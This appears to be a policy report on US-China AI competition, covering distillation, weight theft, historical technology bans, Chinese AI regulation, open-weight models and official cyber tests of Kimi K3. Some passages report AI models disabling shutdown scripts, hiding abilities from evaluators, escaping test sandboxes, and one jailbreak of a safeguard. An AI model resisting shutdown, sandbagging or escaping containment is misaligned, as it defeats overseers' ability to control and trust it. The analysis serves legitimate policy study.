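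Such a delay would not hurt all Chinese laboratories equally. Interconnected complains that American critics treat distillation as a practice of all Chinese laboratories, when Anthropic had at that point accused only three of many. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distilling Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to move ahead. If the ban works, an American delay would affect ByteDance less than Moonshot or Alibaba.

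### Chinese advances without an American leader

Chinese laboratories have made important discoveries of their own. Moonshot says two design changes make Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. At 3.25 months per doubling, an improvement of that size would be worth about 4.3 months if only Chinese companies had it.

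But American companies can adopt Chinese methods too, especially because Chinese laboratories publish so many of their models. Like Anthropic, Ho thinks laboratories with more chips are more likely to find better methods first, because they can run more experiments. Google produced the basic design of modern language models and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models, and both companies have plenty of chips.

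That comparison assumes that American companies keep experimenting. If an American rule limited their experiments and China had no such rule, the difference would shrink. Chinese companies would also have more reason to do original research because they would have less to copy. AI Under Heaven argues that Chinese laboratories imitate partly because imitation is the quickest way to compete, so their current dependence doesn't show how they would behave if American progress slowed for several years.

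### Stolen models

Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the whole model, whereas distillation transfers only some of its abilities. Delaying a release does not prevent theft and may make it more attractive, because there would be no public version to learn from and the unreleased model would be further ahead.

Stealing the newest American model would let Chinese companies catch up in the models they can run, but they would still be short of chips, so they could run fewer copies and would be slower to train the next model. CNAS notes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights. But a single theft could undo months of slowdown or delay, so the case for either depends on good security.

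### When AI speeds up its own development

In April 2026 Ho said that AI's help with research at leading companies was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing". He expected that to change within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more copies of better models on their research, and their lead could grow even if the ratio of computing power between them and their followers stayed the same.

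When AI progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months can mean a larger gap in capability. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader with a six-month advantage can do tasks 2.8 times as long as its follower can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the tasks would be eight times as long. The follower would still reach each level six months later, but would be much further behind on any given day. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in July in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now" even though he put Kimi K3 four to six months behind, a shorter lag than before.

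Faster progress makes a slowdown more valuable for safety and more dangerous to do alone. A limit on automated research would apply just when AI was advancing fastest and researchers most needed time to check it. But if American companies kept the limit for longer than their lead, a Chinese laboratory could reach the same stage, continue without one, and be well ahead within a few months. With a true lead of nine months, a 90-day pause would leave about six months even if China did not slow down. Repeated pauses would use up the rest unless American companies regained some of the lead between them.

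It is also unclear how much of a lead anyone would be willing to give up. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody gave a clear answer, she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological, because Americans who fear losing to China can always find reasons to worry besides its models, such as its resources or ambitions. If she is right, tighter export controls and better protection against distillation could lengthen the lead without making Washington willing to slow down.

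## What happened when other technologies were banned

Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a prediction about what others do when one country gives up a technology. Three earlier bans tested similar predictions. A Chinese scientist ignored the ban on gene-edited babies, and China sent him to prison. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme known. Chinese factories went back to the banned gas CFC-11, and emissions of the gas fell again a few years later. Someone broke the rule each time, but the violations differed greatly in their scale, how long they lasted and how they ended.

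### Gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, led a team that edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA, and implanted them in two women. The team disabled a gene called CCR5, which helps HIV enter cells, hoping to make the children of HIV-positive fathers resistant to the virus. One woman had twin girls in 2018, and a third child was reportedly born in 2019.

Chinese guidelines already barred changing the genomes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. But ministry guidelines are harder to enforce than a law, as *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* explains, and breaking them carried no specific criminal charge. A similar act could bring up to ten years in prison in Britain and 20 in France. The United States relied on federal funding limits and on the Food and Drug Administration,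 which must approve clinical trials and had approved none of this kind.

The project stayed secret for more than two years. Chinese investigators, quoted in *Making sense of it all*, found that He Jiankui began assembling a team that included foreigners in June 2016. He forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Because people with HIV could not legally use assisted reproduction, his team sent other people to take the couples' blood tests. He wanted recognition, which he could not get without revealing the work. It became public in November 2018, just before he presented it at a scientific summit in Hong Kong.

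On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to *Human genome editing*. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because China had no law against gene-edited births. An amendment to the criminal law that took effect on 1 March 2021 made it a crime to implant edited embryos, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*. Ethics guidelines from July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible, but would allow it in future if it became safe and society broadly agreed. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) finds these guidelines more favourable to innovation than earlier policy.

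China gave up little by enforcing the ban. Doctors have other ways to stop parents passing on HIV, and couples who carry a genetic disease can often have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Companies could still pursue the most profitable use of the technology, editing patients' cells in ways their future children won't inherit. By 2023 an international register listed more than 80 trials of such CRISPR treatments, over 20 of them in mainland China.

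A weaker norm, against editing embryos even in the laboratory, did not last. In 2015 a Chinese team led by Huang Junjiu edited embryos that could never have become babies. Western scientists had generally avoided such experiments, and several condemned this one. Within five years researchers had published more than ten similar studies, and Zou and colleagues report that the controversy has ended in many countries. Critics of restraint would expect this, since one country went ahead and others followed. But other countries did not follow He Jiankui. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found 70 with clear policies against gene-edited births and none that allowed them. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness but did not get his government's approval.

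### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union also signed, but in April 1974, a year before the convention took effect, it created Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian enterprise. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and ran five major military research institutes and five factories that could make either weapons or civilian products. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

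The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellite pictures were little help, because a vaccine factory looks much like one that makes weapons.

Western governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Washington suspected a breach of the treaty but could not prove it. Ten years later the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, confirmed this after defecting in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

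Having nuclear weapons to deter an attack made it easier for Nixon to give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but its leaders did not see them as a sufficient substitute. Mistrust may have been part of the reason. Alibek later said he had believed the Americans were cheating until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders believed this too, they may have been in an assurance game, and inspections could have changed their minds. But leaders who wanted the weapons regardless would also have told their scientists that the Americans were cheating.

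The United States gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union did not, so people who think restraint is pointless can fairly cite this case. The Soviet Union took the lead but never found a way to turn it into a decisive advantage, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. American restraint would have been far more dangerous if biological weapons could have overcome that deterrent.

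### CFC-11 in insulating foam

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into the foam that insulates buildings and refrigerators. The gas destroys the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country has ratified, reported production of CFC-11 had ended by 2010.

CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average. If all emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by roughly 1/52, or 1.9 percent, a year. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11, so scientists expected a slower decline that would speed up as the leaks diminished, but the decline slowed instead. In May 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2013, even though countries reported almost no production.

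They had calculated the worldwide total from measurements at remote stations, which could not show exactly where the gas came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When wind carries polluted air past such a station, the concentration rises briefly. A computer model of the winds traces the air back to the areas it crossed. Scientists combine many of these episodes to estimate how much each area emitted. The study found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

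Two studies in 2021 found that emissions had fallen again. The table gives their estimates in tonnes a year, taken from a fact sheet by NOAA (2021), the American agency that studies the atmosphere.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

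Companies cheated to save money. *Blowing It* (2018), an undercover investigation by the environmental campaign group EIA, found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces using CFC-11. Producers and traders told EIA that most of the country's foam industry preferred it for its "better quality and lower price". The legal substitute had become more expensive. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports EIA's explanation for the price rise, which is that China tightened its building standards in 2012 and began phasing out the substitute a year later because it also damages ozone. The phase-out was the treaty's next stage, and it made breaking the earlier ban on CFC-11 more profitable.

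China at first dismissed EIA's report as "baseless accusations". By November 2018 it had inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It then gave inspectors portable detectors, offered rewards for tips and later raised penalties. Yang shows that other countries had some leverage. China had received more than any other country from the fund that helps developing countries comply, and Japan warned that it might be hard to maintain the level of support for the fund if illegal production continued.

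Stephen Montzka, who led the team that discovered the problem, called the episode a "major test" that the treaty appeared to have passed, according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. But it is unclear how the cheating ended. Inspectors found only three illegal plants, all small, while the treaty's technical experts thought someone was making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, Cooling Post reports. Production seems to have begun falling in 2017–2018, partly before the discovery became public. Eastern China accounts for only about 60 percent of the worldwide drop, with a wide margin of error, and nobody has located the rest because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

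Liu, Duan and colleagues argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (2025) that leaks from old foam explain part of the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and that other researchers have therefore overestimated illegal production. But old foam does not easily explain why eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, rose and fell at about the same time as CFC-11 emissions.

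NOAA concluded that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Legal emissions may do more harm. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* summarises a 2026 study which found that leaks from these uses could delay recovery by six to 11 years.

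### Four conditions for a ban to hold

A ban is more likely to hold if breaking it brings little gain, if outsiders can see violations, if someone is able and willing to punish violators, and if people have an acceptable substitute for what is banned. The table shows how these conditions apply to the three bans and to a possible limit on advanced AI.

| Ban | Gain from cheating | Visibility | Enforcer | Substitute |
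|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | fame for a scientist | low, until he announced it | Chinese courts | embryo testing, other HIV prevention |
| Biological weapons | possible military advantage | low, until insiders defected | none | nuclear weapons |
| CFC-11 | cheaper foam | high near monitoring stations | Chinese inspectors, under foreign pressure | other gases, at a higher price |
| Advanced AI | very large military and commercial gains | high for big data centres, low for algorithms and copied models | each government, over its own companies | existing models, for many uses |

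In the two Chinese cases, China enforced the rules itself, and no foreign police force punished anyone. It did so because a scientist and some foam makers gained from breaking the rules while the country as a whole lost money or reputation. In the Soviet case, national enforcement was useless because the government itself was cheating.

### How AI compares

AI companies are like the foam makers in that their government can inspect and punish them. But governments also want powerful AI for themselves, as Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons. Whether Beijing or Washington would enforce a limit probably depends on what it covers. Both would lose if an AI model helped a terrorist make a virus, so each has its own reason to stop companies from releasing such a model. A limit on how powerful AI may become is closer to the biological weapons ban, because a government might expect to gain by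 secretly breaking it.

None of the three technologies offered military and economic benefits as large as AI's. Cheaper foam was worth little to the Chinese state, and biological weapons had almost no commercial value. China's enforcement of the other two bans is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a costly limit on AI. The Soviet programme doesn't show that China would cheat, because the Soviet Union faced no inspections and China might. These cases were picked for their differences, so they can't be used to estimate how often bans succeed.

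Large data centres, such as those Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, are easier to find than secret laboratories. But as with a Soviet vaccine factory, a data centre's buildings and electricity use don't show what it is used for. Training a model also releases no distinctive gas that a monitoring station in a neighbouring country could detect.

Algorithms and model weights are even harder to control, because a researcher can memorise an idea and a thief can carry a model's weights on a few hard drives. CFC-11 also keeps leaking from products after factories stop making it. NOAA reports an estimate that products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more of the gas in 2019 than before 2013. That supply will eventually run out, but anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies.

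Whether a banned technology has an acceptable substitute depends on who wants it. Most businesses could manage with existing models if governments delayed more powerful ones, just as biotechnology companies can make money from gene therapy without editing embryos. A government that fears a rival's more powerful AI has no such substitute. Even for businesses, the experience with CFC-11 suggests that a substitute works only if it stays affordable.

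An AI agreement would also have to expose cheating much faster than earlier bans did. Biopreparat had existed for 15 years before Pasechnik revealed its scale. CFC-11 emissions rose for about five years before scientists announced the increase, and He Jiankui's project to create gene-edited babies stayed hidden for more than two. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of illegal emissions, but the American lead in AI is usually less than a year. If inspectors took even two years to detect a violation, a country secretly breaking a limit on AI could catch up and move ahead before anyone noticed.

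## How China regulates its own AI, and why

China enforced the bans on gene-edited babies and CFC-11, but it has set no limit on how powerful an AI model may become. Its binding AI rules mostly cover what companies offer to the public. Chinese officials increasingly write about AI that escapes human control, but so far mainly in advice, plans and draft standards.

### Which rules are binding

The main regulation for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. It was China's first regulation of generative AI, and it requires companies to use lawfully sourced data and models, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China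 (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures exempt developers that do not offer their model to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it in its own research without registering it.

In 2024 TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, set out how to test a chatbot before registration. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The test covers threats to state power and violations of "core socialist values", as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy. It is better at catching common failures than rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and finding one such answer would not be enough to fail the model.

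Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and with hidden data in the file. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above these regulations but deals with AI only in general terms. It supports basic research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight.

| Document | Legal force | Main content |
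|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | binding regulation | assessment and registration of public services |
| Labelling rules (2025) | binding regulation | visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | law | general duties on AI research, ethics and risk |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | government policy | ability to detect, stop and reverse an agent's mistakes |
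| National standard on agent safety | will be mandatory, still a draft | safety requirements for AI agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | advice | a list of risks and recommended responses |

The guidelines on agents come from the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says the mandatory standard on agents would be the first in the world.

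China has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 a deputy justice minister called one a priority for the year, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. Officials were still promising faster legislation in November.

### How loss of control entered official documents

For years it was unclear whether Chinese officials shared Western scientists' worries about catastrophic AI. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, found growing evidence that they did. He traced the concern to elite Chinese scientists. It seemed to have reached the leadership by July 2024, when a major Communist Party document called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Sheehan thought the concern was still tied to competition with the United States.

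TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework two months later, under the CAC's guidance. The framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*.

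TC260's latest framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), relies less on speculation than earlier versions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of test environments to attack real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

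But TC260 calls promoting innovation "the first priority" of AI governance, and its recommendations do not bind companies. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. By contrast, a foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

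### The planning agency and *Qiushi* in November 2026

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, promised faster legislation and safety standards covering AI systems from development through use. Developers would have to manage risks more strictly and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. If the standards cover development, they could apply to models that a company never offers to the public, which the 2023 measures do not cover.

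Wang also promised companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let them try new products under looser rules. China will keep encouraging open AI models until at least 2030. Wang announced no limit on how capable models may become or how fast companies may improve them.

An essay of 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in describing the danger. The writer, named as Qing Yuan, said frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The writer warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

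Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not mean AI that rapidly improves itself.

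The essay's proposals are milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines, early warning and emergency plans, but also room for industry to experiment. International cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The writer attacks export controls and does not call for a slowdown. A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website accepted that loss of control is a real risk, but argued that the answer is faster governance and "absolutely not" refusing to develop AI.

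### Political control and fear of losing control

China's binding rules require developers to show that a chatbot avoids political offence before they release it to the public, but none yet requires them to show that a model cannot escape from its servers. Observers who doubt that China would limit AI for safety's sake can point to this gap.

The AI risks that China's security minister emphasises also give Beijing little reason to hold back, because better Chinese AI would help with most of them. The minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September, during the uproar over American warnings about extinction. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention extinction. His main worry was that deepfakes and influence operations could destabilise society, and his second was cyberattacks. He also warned that hostile forces could use AI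 against China's political system and ideology, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

However, political control can't explain everything in the official documents. A model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem even if it never criticises the Party. A government determined to control its society also has a strong reason to fear a technology it can't control, so evidence of censorship does not show that the fear is insincere.

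The fear also doesn't look like a response to Western pressure. TC260 first described AI competing with humans for control in 2024, two years before Amodei called for a slowdown. Many of the warnings also appear in Chinese documents that contain instructions for Chinese companies, which makes them better evidence of official thinking than speeches at international conferences, although *Qiushi* published its essay three days before President Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen.

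CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says Chinese policymakers generally see AI as "powerful but governable". An official who fears AI but believes that standards and state supervision can contain the danger has no reason to stop development. Tse says Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are, but differ on how to describe and rank them.

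Being behind may even encourage Chinese companies to speed up. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that worry American companies. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he accepted the need for balance, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

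### Is China racing towards general AI?

How much Beijing would give up by accepting a limit on AI depends on what it wants from the technology. A cap on the most powerful models would block its main goal if it is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or surpasses human experts in almost every field. If it wants better factories and hospitals, weaker models could provide much of what it needs.

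Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to reach AGI. The "AI Plus" programme combines AI with manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services. In October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines promising to carry out the programme in full and to set up risk warnings and emergency responses, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. The guidelines also told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, which suggests that the government does not think the whole contest depends on reaching AGI first.

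Sheehan makes a similar distinction in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews. He says Americans judge each advance by whether it brings AGI closer, while Xi sees AI as something that helps many industries. But Sheehan adds that AI is "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders now care about most. An industrial strategy can still produce very capable models, because they are useful in factories and laboratories too.

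Chinese companies' spending fits the industrial interpretation but doesn't prove it. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. Chan points out that Chinese companies have less capital and too few chips, so they might spend less than American companies even if they wanted AGI just as much.

The laboratories are more ambitious than the government. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that the laboratories are more serious about AGI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say AGI is their goal. According to jacquesthibs, who thinks Chinese companies take AGI seriously but do not yet take superintelligence seriously, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Some Chinese researchers expect robots that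 learn from the physical world to lead to general AI. Qian links this expectation to China's strength in manufacturing and its shortage of chips.

Competition between companies pushes the laboratories forward even without a government race. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would destroy his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that Chinese readers sympathized, and that many distrust American talk of AI risk. A limit on frontier AI would therefore need enforcement inside China even if Beijing sincerely wanted one.

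### What Chinese laboratories do about frontier risks

Some Chinese organisations have adopted the kind of risk policy that Western laboratories publish. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish the thresholds at which a model would become too dangerous, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

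In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with such thresholds. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and uncontrolled AI research. None crossed its "red lines", the level of intolerable risk, but some reached the lower level that calls for extra safeguards. Those results predate the much stronger models of 2026.

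DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The warning is useful to other researchers, but it does not commit DeepSeek to withholding a model.

Chorzempa describes Chinese laboratories as "fast followers" that expect to borrow American methods for making AI safe. Borrowing saves them work, but a method that controls an American model may not control a Chinese model trained differently, and companies don't publish all their methods.

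Outside testing remains limited too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a network of Chinese research institutions that serves as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In June 2025 the network mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, as Anthropic has proposed.

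In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British AI Security Institute sandbox, an isolated environment for testing AI. This was a serious failure, similar to the one that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face's systems. It shows that Chinese models are now capable enough to pose some of the risks Xu thought they might not yet pose.

Moonshot took about four months to follow Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu took about three months or more to follow GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.4. These intervals are no shorter than those of American companies, and Google released models much faster in the autumn. But Chinese companies tend to release a model soon after finishing it, which leaves less time to test the final version.

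### What would count as restraint

The strongest evidence of restraint would be a Chinese company or regulator that held back a frontier model because it was too dangerous, and accepted losing customers or falling further behind. A limit on using new models to build their successors would also count if it slowed companies down. Rules on labeling, registration and incident reporting make AI easier to supervise, but a company can comply with all of them and still develop models at full speed.

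The Chinese state can delay a product. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Beijing made a leading company wait for permission even while that company was trying to catch up with OpenAI. But the approval process was mainly about content, and Baidu could keep improving the model while it waited.

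People familiar with the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 blame American limits on chips and distillation, so the delay doesn't count as restraint. The Reuters survey of China's preparations that NDTV carried in September also has no example of a model that regulators stopped as too dangerous. Such a case might never become public, because a Chinese regulator could tell a company privately to wait. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence about China than it would be about a country where companies and officials often argue in public.

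The mandatory standard for agents should be a better test of whether Beijing will accept rules that could limit its AI capability. It will have done so if the final version requires companies to contain agents during development and forbids the release of any that fail. If companies only have to document the risks and give users an off switch, the standard will make Chinese AI safer to use without slowing work on more powerful systems.

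## Downloadable Chinese models, licensed American models and the reach of national rules

China's main AI rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little about a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. American rules do little about such models either, but Washington has far more control over American ones. In June 2026 it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, and allies began to ask whether they could rely on American AI.

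### Why a downloaded model is hard to regulate

When people use a closed model such as Claude, their requests go to computers run by the developer or its cloud partners. The developer can therefore refuse a request, block an account, withdraw the model or repair a safeguard. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the protections on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier does so more than 99 percent of the time.

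An open-weight model is a set of files. Once someone has downloaded it, the developer cannot see or screen their requests. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous tasks, but a user can train it further until it stops refusing. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but criminals can ignore the licence. If Moonshot later found a dangerous flaw, it could publish a safer version but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

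Kimi K3's size gives some protection against misuse, because few people can run it at home. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200s. But a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent the machines.

### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. The table combines the report's figures with data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, as reported in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank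 First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open models | total to March 2026 | 56% |
| New models built on leading open ones | February 2026 | 70% |
| OpenRouter traffic | 2025 average | 11% |
| OpenRouter traffic | weeks from 8 February 2026 | 30 to 46% |
| OpenRouter traffic | week to 22 November 2026 | at least 53% |

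The November figure is a minimum because it counts only the six Chinese models among the nine most popular.

Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. Automated software can download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much weaker than Kimi K3. Among large models, two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, drew 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for models of their size, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

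OpenRouter counts tokens, not revenue, and Chinese models are much cheaper. If Chinese models handled 53 of every 100 tokens and American models handled the other 47 at ten times the price, American companies would receive about 90 percent of the revenue. OpenRouter's count also leaves out companies that run open models on their own computers or buy directly from a developer.

American companies are among the users of Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 percent of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, though it says that most of its AI is American and that it runs the Chinese models only through approved American providers. The coding company Anysphere built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.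 According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a US government website also used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

### Whether the chip controls encouraged open release

A company short of chips has reason to publish its model, because others can then run it on their own hardware. Developers who fear losing access to foreign AI also have reason to prefer a model they can keep.

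In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such a reaction on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies that developers make to change a project. Around major American policy events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project for those linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The difference was largest around controls on computing power.

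The timing fits the idea that export controls encouraged openness, but does not prove it. Beijing was already promoting open and collaborative innovation in 2015, and Meta published its Llama models without pressure from export controls. Publishing a model is also a cheap way for a company with few customers to attract more. The controls probably strengthened a trend that had other causes.

### What the official tests of Kimi K3 found

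In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task. In one, the model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and had to turn each into a working attack. In the other, it had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

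| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had previously been the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks and reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

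One success in ten attempts is worrying because someone with a private copy of the model can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 65 percent. But ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and a real network would be harder to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, was built with a route through it and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model its initial access.

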